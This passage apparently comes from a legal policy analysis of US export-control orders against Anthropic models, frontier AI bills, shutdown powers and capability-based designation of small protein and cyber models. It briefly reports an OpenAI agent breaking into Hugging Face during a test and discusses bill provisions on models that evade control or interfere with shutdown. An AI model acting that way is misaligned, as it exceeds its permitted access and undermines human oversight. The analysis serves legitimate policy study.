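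The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that a group of federal agencies has identified as essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, including informing one person that an export needs a licence, so it suits the form of the order well.

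However, these controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the process in that subsection must include a period for public comment. Commerce could argue that an interim control would be pointless if officials had to complete the whole process first. But an interim control could still cover the gap between identifying a technology and publishing detailed rules for it, and that reading fits the wording better. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter from four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asks Lutnick whether his department followed the process.

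### Whether a model is "technology"

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks that Commerce's authority is plausible but that its strength depends on whether the department is controlling a model's weights, its outputs or all access to the model.

Model weights are the easiest to fit within the rules, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A Biden administration rule briefly put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and does not enforce it. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

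Lutnick's letter referred to the models and not specifically to their weights. In an article on Mondaq, Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick didn't identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and can hardly refer to modern AI.

This objection matters more for Lutnick's section 4817 ground than for his section 744.22(b) ground, because section 4817 covers only technology, whereas section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the regulations, including software. Commerce could therefore call a model software and still control shipments abroad. That would not help it much inside the United States, where the rule on sharing with foreign nationals covers technology and source code but not compiled software.

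Rozenshtein's more inventive argument is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it explains how to develop or use cyberattack equipment or software that the regulations control. The user clearly receives the answer, so this argument doesn't depend on whether using the model counts as receiving it.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that the order targeted the models and did not mention particular outputs. Most conversations with a general-purpose model also have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

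### Whether remote access is an export

Commerce's position is weakest on ordinary use of a hosted model, where a customer sends a question to a server in the United States and gets an answer back. BIS issued advisory opinions on remote access to cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website after the order. According to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, BIS has consistently treated such access as outside export controls if the user receives no technology or source code.

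The Harvard essay also cites a 2016 BIS statement that merely potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can copy its abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has warned. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which someone works out a program's source code from the compiled version. The essay argues that because the rule on sharing with foreign nationals in the United States excludes compiled software despite that risk, the risk of distillation should not make access to a model count as a release.

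The comparison works better for users inside the United States than for those abroad, because sending compiled software to another country is an ordinary export. For a user in Canada, the opinions on cloud software provide the stronger argument against Commerce.

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that the bill would let Commerce require licences for foreigners' access to controlled items through a cloud network or similar system. Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of US software hosted online.

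Critics of the order reasonably cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power, and the bill is consistent with what BIS had told companies for years. It does not settle the matter, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that already exists, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law. The bill was still before a Senate committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

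### A worldwide order under a rule about certain countries

Even if access to a model is an export, section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries. The Harvard essay calls it odd to rely on this rule for an order covering every foreign national. Mayer Brown's article says such an order is unprecedented.

Commerce could point out that internet users can hide their location, and that a customer in a friendly country could pass its access to others. The rule also covers the named countries' military-intelligence bodies wherever they are. Mayer Brown's article accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for finding a risk.

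That supports a broad order, but perhaps not one this broad. The power is to require a licence for "specific exports", and an order that covered all exports does not seem specific. A Canadian employee of a legal software company would have needed a licence under a procedure that asks applicants for all known information about military-intelligence uses. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted more than 100 institutions and their foreign staff, so it could have treated at least some customers separately from the start.

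Unlike section 744.22(b), section 4817 is not limited to certain countries, although the Secretary must consider lists of restricted countries and the likely users when deciding how strict a control should be. Commerce might therefore rely on section 4817 for the order's worldwide scope. But it would then need to show that it had properly identified the technology, which section 744.22(b) does not require. Neither section clearly supports the whole order.

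Section 4817 also helps Anthropic's customers by forbidding controls on technology described in section 1702(b), the part of the emergency powers law that protects "informational materials" such as publications. The U.S. Code applies this protection to any control that Commerce bases on section 4817. The Harvard essay presents the protection as something the export regulations lack, which may be true of the regulations in general. Legion argued that the order restricted informational materials, but it dropped the case before a judge could decide whether an AI model's answers qualify.

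### Reasons, standards and hearings

Anthropic received no written explanation of the national security concern, and said officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. According to Sacks, the company had some warning and a chance to fix the problem before the letter arrived. A hearing, unlike an informal request, would have let the company see the evidence and answer it before a decision.

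The government also had no published standard for deciding which models to control. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, distinguishes two possible criteria. Officials could control only models that give an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere, or they could control any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence assumes the first criterion, because its main point is that other models could do the same things. The second is easier to apply and lets officials act before a capability spreads, but it could cover nearly every advanced model. Hoefer notes that the government already tests such models before release through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. However, it has no published rule on which test results lead to which restrictions.

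The four House members asked what evidence and criteria Commerce had used, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers or planned to, and whether it would make a general rule after public comment. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. This added to suspicion that officials were singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

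The two sides eventually negotiated, and Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government research. Neither provision that Lutnick cited requires any of this. The government obtained a similar result from OpenAI, though there is no known letter to that company. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

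Omitting some of this procedure is defensible in an emergency. If a model makes serious cyberattacks easier, attackers could use it during a month of public comment. But officials could act first and give written reasons and a hearing soon afterwards. Just Security suggests that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have few options other than private, one-off orders.

### What a court could review

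US agencies normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public comment on most new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control functions from the Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with only two exceptions, one of them in the section on penalties. The exemption is in section 4821, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4822*.

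A company therefore can't use that Act to argue that Commerce ignored evidence, gave poor reasons or treated similar models differently. It can still claim that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion, for example, claimed that the order went beyond the export statute. Such claims are harder to win, because a court might find the government's reading of the facts unconvincing and still conclude that the statute allowed the order.

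Congress did not have to make the exemption this broad. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, criticised a similar exemption in an earlier export law. It argued that much export licensing resembles the work of other agencies, and that the Procedure Act already makes allowances for military and foreign affairs.

### A closed cyber tool

Section 744.22(b) is not limited to general-purpose models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a small US company built a narrow model that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them, and offered it only through a website, Commerce could send the company a letter the day it learned of the tool. According to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, cybersecurity tools sold as cloud services could face this treatment if BIS extends its reasoning.

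In some ways the power suits this tool better than it suited Fable 5. A foreign military-intelligence agency would have an obvious use for the tool, so officials could explain the risk more easily. A company with a few hundred business customers could probably check who they were, so it might not have to shut the service down for everyone. Commerce could also write a narrower order, for example one requiring licences only for customers in the named countries or with suspicious ownership.

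The doubt about remote access would remain unless the company sent customers copies of the software to run themselves, since sending a copy abroad is clearly an export. Commerce would also have to learn that the tool existed. It heard about Fable 5 from Amazon, and a little-known product might not attract such a capable tester.

### A protein model with open weights

If a US laboratory trained a protein-design model similar to the open version of ESM3 and posted the weights for anyone to download, military intelligence would be an awkward ground for controlling it. According to Just Security, Commerce can also send "is informed" letters about activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and that ground would fit a dangerous biological model better.

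The exclusion for published software is a larger problem. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is generally not subject to the export regulations once its owner has made it public without restricting further distribution. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items that are subject to the regulations, so a letter under it would have no effect on weights that met this test.

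The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have used the same exclusion because so many people had access to Fable 5. This is one of the essay's weaker arguments, because Fable's customers could get answers from the model but could not obtain or pass on the model itself. The suggestion also conflicts with the essay's main argument. If giving people access to a model does not release its technology, it is hard to see how the same access could publish that technology.

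Commerce would have a better chance if it acted before the laboratory published anything. Unpublished weights can be subject to the regulations, although some university work falls under the separate exclusion for fundamental research. If officials learned of the model in time, they could require a licence to send the weights abroad and could argue that posting them online was an export too. The laboratory would probably object on free speech grounds, since the exclusion for published material partly reflects the First Amendment.

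The exclusion could also penalise caution. A laboratory that vetted everyone who asked for the weights and barred them from sharing copies would probably not have "published" the model, so Commerce could still control it, while one that released the same weights to everyone would have a much stronger claim to be exempt. BIS could change this by regulation, since the exclusion already has exceptions, but a new exception would come too late for any model that people had already downloaded.

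## US frontier AI laws and bills: who may change the scope

No frontier AI law enacted by a US state appears to let an agency extend the law to a small protein-design or cyber model, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Of the federal bills introduced in 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act contains the clearest power to extend its rules to smaller models. The FRONTIER Act would let an agency raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it.

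Two hypothetical models show how much these differences matter. One is a protein-design model the size of ESM3-open that a university publishes as open weights. The other is a narrow cyber model that a small company sells through a website. It finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them.

### The 2023 threshold for biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests and how they protected the weights. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

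The lower threshold covered the leading biological models but not the small ones. The largest ESM3 model exceeded it, but ESM3-open did not. Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion base pairs, would have exceeded it by a factor of about 20. The order had no equivalent threshold for cyber models.

The order directed the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Both figures applied only until the Secretary did so. Commerce could therefore have lowered the biological threshold without going to Congress.

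The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" would still have been a constraint, because it called for broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and usefulness in a wide range of contexts. ESM3-open, with 1.4 billion parameters, would have been too small to meet it whatever the compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no later federal rule appears to have revived the lower figure.

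### California's vetoed SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and some expensive adaptations of those models.

From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the statute allowed the $100 million minimum training cost to change only with inflation. That minimum would have excluded small models even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to almost zero. At $2 an hour for a rented chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training the largest ESM3 would cost about $1.5 million, and training ESM3-open would cost less than $4,000.

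Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was a good argument for a wider law, but the replacement he signed a year later also applied only to very large models.

### The state laws in force or enacted

The replacement, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, says it makes frontier developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and spares smaller companies unnecessary burdens. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

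The university's protein model fails both tests because it is about 37,000 times below the compute threshold and is not general. The law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it either. According to the text at CounselStack, the risk must come from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model, and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. As in the EU's AI Act, the definition covers only risks from models already in the regulated class.

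No California agency can change the definitions that set the scope of the state's frontier AI law. The Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations, and it may decline. The department could, for example, recommend a lower threshold for biological models, like the one in Biden's executive order.

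New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to SB 53, including a $500 million revenue threshold for developers. The Act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office might write detailed rules, but an agency can't normally replace a definition in the statute.

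Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups all three laws with other state bills that centre on written safety frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the three as closely related statutes. If Illinois uses the same kind of definition as California, its law covers neither the university's protein model nor the company's cyber model.

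### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 instead uses an evaluation to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to California Insider. The government then asks the developer of a covered model to help choose "trusted partners", which receive the model before the public so that they can better secure critical infrastructure.

An evaluation can measure what a model does, so it might identify a small cyber model that a compute threshold would miss. But the word "frontier" suggests that officials will mostly look at the largest models, and the order's emphasis on cybersecurity makes it less relevant to protein models.

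MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that the order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so the small cyber company could decline. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models ten days later, it relied on export law rather than the order.

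### Earlier bills that left changes to Congress

Some legislators noticed the problem of narrow models before 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) reproduces a bill that covered both general-purpose models and models designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber capabilities. A narrow model could therefore qualify without anyone having to show that it was general-purpose.

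But the bill applied the same threshold of 10^26 operations to both kinds. The largest ESM3 model used less than one-ninetieth of that. With a lower threshold for narrow models, the bill would have been one of the better fits for biological tools. The Commerce Secretary would have had to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, but could not have made them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release. The threshold was again 10^26. According to Biometric Update, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This gives the agency slightly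 more influence than a recommendation would, since Congress would receive a finished text to vote on, but it would still be a slow way to deal with one dangerous model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that during a test, one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems and cut off users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days.

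The starting definitions are narrow. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a technology qualifies only if its development used computing that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The university and the small cyber company fall far below these thresholds.

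However, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The Secretary could broaden or narrow the definitions without approval from Congress. The factors to consider include the technology's capabilities, how its developer releases the weights, the burden on small businesses, and the need to cover organisations that could advance cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities.

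CISA could therefore drop both dollar figures for companies that sell tools able to exploit serious software flaws. That rule would cover the small cyber company and its competitors, including ones CISA does not know about. The company could comply fairly easily because it runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off.

The university's protein model would probably fall outside even a much wider rule, because the bill exempts anyone who operates a technology, or makes it available, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. CISA cannot remove that exemption. A company that released a small model under a non-commercial licence might also claim it, but the claim would be weaker if the company sold access to a larger version and CISA treated the two as one technology. A duty to keep a shutdown switch also would not stop other people from running their own copies of the weights.

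The emergency power is narrower than the power over definitions. The Secretary can order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, so a test showing that a model could design a dangerous virus would not be enough. Covered incidents include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct by the technology that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

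The bipartisan "kill switch" bill would let CISA decide by rule which companies and technologies are covered, but not which incidents. Widening the definition of incidents would therefore need an act of Congress, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also decide which incidents are covered.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill could exclude the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

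A company that receives a shutdown order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It must obey the order in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require safety reports, audits and independent assessments, with more duties for richer developers.

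The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model much as California does, as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Under Secretary may "by regulation increase" this threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds for larger developers, but the bill gives no power to lower any of them.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the review every two years considers only whether to raise it. If officials found a dangerous class of models just below 10^26, they would have to ask Congress to act.

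Even a power to lower the compute threshold would not bring the protein model under the bill, because the bill also requires generality. The cyber model is more likely to be covered if it is adapted from a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If the base model took 2 × 10^26 operations, any model adapted from it would exceed the threshold. But the bill doesn't make clear whether a second company that only did the fine-tuning would be a "frontier developer". A narrow cyber model trained from scratch would be outside the bill.

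The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict an individual frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A federal court in Washington could review final orders.

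These protections are much stronger than those Anthropic had in June 2026. But like the rest of the bill, the power covers only frontier models, so the Secretary cannot issue an order against any other model, however imminent the danger.

The one exception covers models related to a frontier model that is already under an order. The order also applies to modified versions of that model, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed ones, and to any model developed after the order that learned substantially from the restricted model's outputs or weights. A small distilled cyber model could therefore come under control without having to meet a compute test itself.

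The exception doesn't cover a model distilled before the order. The order also binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act together with them, so an unrelated company that had downloaded the weights earlier could argue that it was acting alone.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to other powers

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. This rule looks like a response to the June licence order, though Commerce could argue that concern about foreign military intelligence is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

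The rule would protect only frontier developers, because it defines the protection by model size. Commerce could still try to stop the small cyber company from serving foreign customers by sending an "is informed" letter under the export regulations, with no hearing and little judicial review. The sponsors may not have intended to give small developers weaker procedural protection than large ones.

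It is less clear whether states could fill the gap for small models. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It defines a developer as anyone who builds an AI model, which includes the university. Much of the restriction refers to catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to frontier models, so a state might still be able to require a risk assessment for a protein model. The incident reporting part is broader and refers to safety incidents involving any AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI systems.

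### Reviews and permits before release

Two other bills would apply before a developer releases a model, early enough to matter for open weights. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to "covered foundation models" before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

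The subject of this review suits both hypothetical models well, but whether either would be reviewed depends on what "covered foundation model" means and how much freedom Commerce would have in writing the regulations. Biologists often call large protein models foundation models, but that usage won't matter if the bill requires generality, as California and the FRONTIER Act do.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, would go much further. Its main backers are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system for work on "advanced" AI, run by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department's secretary would have full authority to define "advanced", and the threshold could change as the technology develops.

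On that description, the secretary could decide that a small model with a dangerous biological or cyber skill was "advanced". A developer might reply that the word implies something close to the state of the art in AI generally. The bill supports the developer's reading because its purpose is to prevent systems that escape human control, not to regulate laboratory tools.

The ban on superintelligence itself is harder to apply to a cyber tool. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary saying the ban covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. Many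 hacking tools can do that, so if one criterion were enough, the bill would ban ordinary security software. It makes more sense to require several criteria together, which would leave the company's narrow cyber model outside the ban.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported on a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let the government halt a model only with a judge's approval. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA, quotes a company spokesperson as saying the bill represents proposals that Anthropic published in June.

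Anthropic's draft is separate from the Senate draft that Reuters had reported in September, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also treats them as separate bills. According to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, the Senate draft would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block a release, and the company could then challenge that decision in federal court. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a release.

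Anthropic had already supported a government power to block or deter dangerous deployments in its June framework. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would apply to models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but the financial test would exclude the university and the small cyber company.

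The October draft would cover only foreseeable and imminent risks of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft omits chemical weapons, so it would not cover a danger like the one in the 2022 toxin experiment, even from a very large model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

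Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said its two main weaknesses were the emergency power and the almost complete lack of rulemaking. The second matters more for small models, because an agency that can't write rules probably can't extend a definition to cover them. Bullock also gave a reason for both choices, which is that someone who takes safety seriously might still not trust a President with broad powers over an AI company the President dislikes.

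Anthropic had obvious reason for that distrust after June, but it also has a commercial interest in making its models hard to suspend. thezvi argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company seemed more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Both concerns can be reasonable. Requiring a judge's approval protects an unpopular company, and it would protect the company just as well if the bill covered a broader list of risks and allowed the scope to be updated.

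### Agency orders, class definitions and court orders

The bills give officials three kinds of power. An agency order is the fastest, since a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It also disrupts other companies the least. But it applies only to models the statute already covers, so it can't bring a small model under regulation.

The power to define the covered class in the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary add small cyber tools. The new rule would treat all developers of these tools alike, but writing it would take months, and a badly written rule would burden harmless products. The agency would need a description that separates dangerous models from similar ones, perhaps based on capability tests that researchers have proposed.

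Requiring a court order means that an independent judge decides before the developer loses its product. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but Commerce would have to gather evidence that a judge could assess, some of it classified or highly technical. A court order, like an agency order, can only apply to models within the statute's scope.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft also require an "imminent" risk. An AI agent attacking a power company's network would easily meet this test, but a protein model that could help someone design a virus might not, because that person would still need materials, laboratory work and time. By the time officials could show that an attack was imminent, the model's weights would probably have been public for months. To cover such models, a power would need to let officials act on a dangerous capability before release.

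For the two hypothetical models, the power to change the definition is more useful than the power to issue an order. Ideally, a law would include both, with rules to cover a class of small models and orders for urgent cases within that class. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to this, but it allows orders only after an incident.

### The position in December 2026

None of these federal bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted a vote on it before the session ended.

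On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reporting, and AI systems that help build other AI systems, but don't include a power to lower the compute threshold.

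Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto from President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI development. Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Law, order or bill | Scope | Who may change it | Small protein or cyber model |
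|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Commerce Secretary | Not covered at the original figures |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | State agency, for the compute figure only | Not covered |
| SB 53 (in force) | General-purpose, above 10^26 | Legislature, after yearly agency advice | Not covered |
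| RAISE Act (applies from January 2027) | Close to SB 53 | Apparently only the legislature | Apparently not covered |
| SB 315 (enacted) | Closely related to SB 53 | Apparently only the legislature | Probably not covered |
| June 2026 executive order | Models evaluated as "covered frontier models" | Agencies that set up the framework | Cyber model possible, but only if its developer volunteers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million in compute and $500 million in revenue | Homeland Security Secretary, by rule | Cyber model possible after a new rule; university's protein model exempt |
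| FRONTIER Act | General-purpose, above 10^26 | Under Secretary, upwards only | Not covered, except some models derived from a frontier model |
| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models" | Possibly Commerce, through its regulations | Depends on the definition |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and "advanced" AI | Secretary of a new department | Possible, if the secretary defines "advanced" widely |
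| Anthropic's draft | The most powerful models | Almost no agency rulemaking | Apparently not covered |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Still under negotiation in September | Unlikely |

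## Proposals to designate models by tested capability

A capability trigger applies duties to a model once someone finds it can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of the model's size, cost or number of users. It could cover a protein-design model that is not general-purpose. Researchers have produced much of the evidence such a rule would need, mainly for biological models, but none of the main proposals includes a full draft of the legal power. Timing is the hardest problem, because most of the proposed methods assess models that people can already download.

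### From referral to review

Suppose a university laboratory plans to publish the weights of a model that predicts how mutations change a virus. No single proposal covers every step from that plan to a designation, but a complete procedure could combine parts of several, with time limits like those in recent US bills:

1. The laboratory notifies the regulator because its model belongs to a published category, such as models trained on viruses that infect humans. Research funders, journals and other scientists can also refer a model.
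2. Officials and outside biologists compare the model's documentation with a confidential list of dangerous capabilities. They don't run the model.
3. If they find cause for concern, the laboratory must hold back the weights for a fixed period, for example 60 days. It can go on using the model internally.
4. Vetted testers run the model on a task that stands in for the dangerous one.
5. The regulator decides whether the result meets the legal standard, after giving the laboratory its reasons and a chance to answer them.
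6. If the regulator designates the model, the laboratory may offer it only to approved users. The designation ends after a year unless the regulator renews it on current evidence.

The legal standard is the hardest part to write. A test score shows what a model can do in a test, but not how many more attacks would succeed because of the model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes this point about the biological tests that large AI companies run. It offers a way to estimate the added risk using historical cases, expert judgement and comparable events. A regulator could make one such estimate for each dangerous capability and use it to set a threshold score. Making a new estimate for every model would be slow, and each developer could dispute the assumptions.

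The standard could also be relative, covering only models that do a dangerous task much better than free tools. This would exempt models that add nothing new. But developers often improve on each other in small steps, so ten models in a row could bring a large increase in capability without any of them meeting the standard. A fixed pass mark avoids this problem, though the regulator should probably lift a designation once several free tools have reached it.

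Chan and colleagues base risk tiers on a tool's capability for misuse, how easily people can get it, and how much harm the biological function could do. Under that approach, the laboratory's model might meet the standard if anyone could download it, but not if only vetted researchers could use it through a website. The laboratory could therefore avoid designation by restricting access, which the regulator would want.

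### Starting with published evidence

Most existing work concerns paper-based assessment. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) proposes that governments regularly review the scientific literature on these tools. They would list dangerous capabilities, estimate how much risk each adds, and look for published signs that released tools have them. Officials would keep the results confidential, because even a summary of published papers could draw attention to dangerous information.

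Such a review binds nobody, but Halstead suggested that its results could justify further tests, voluntary guidance or new rules. He also suggested that governments might eventually need to approve especially high-risk tools before publication, but didn't say who would give approval or on what standard. His analysis is therefore an argument for gathering evidence, and perhaps for a legal power later.

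The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, also recommended starting with the literature. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues explain why a regulator can't just copy the tests used on chatbots. A test of whether a tool can design new toxins is useless for a tool that assembles genomes. Training compute isn't much help in choosing which tools to test, either. AlphaFold 2, a well-known model that predicts protein structures, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, about 3% of the EU's threshold of 10^23.

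Smith and colleagues proposed using the literature and conversations with experts to assess a broad range of tools. If a type of tool looked risky and the literature left important questions open, people would probe the tools directly for harmful output. The findings could help them build automated tests for later models. CLTR wanted the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to lead the assessment and repeat it regularly.

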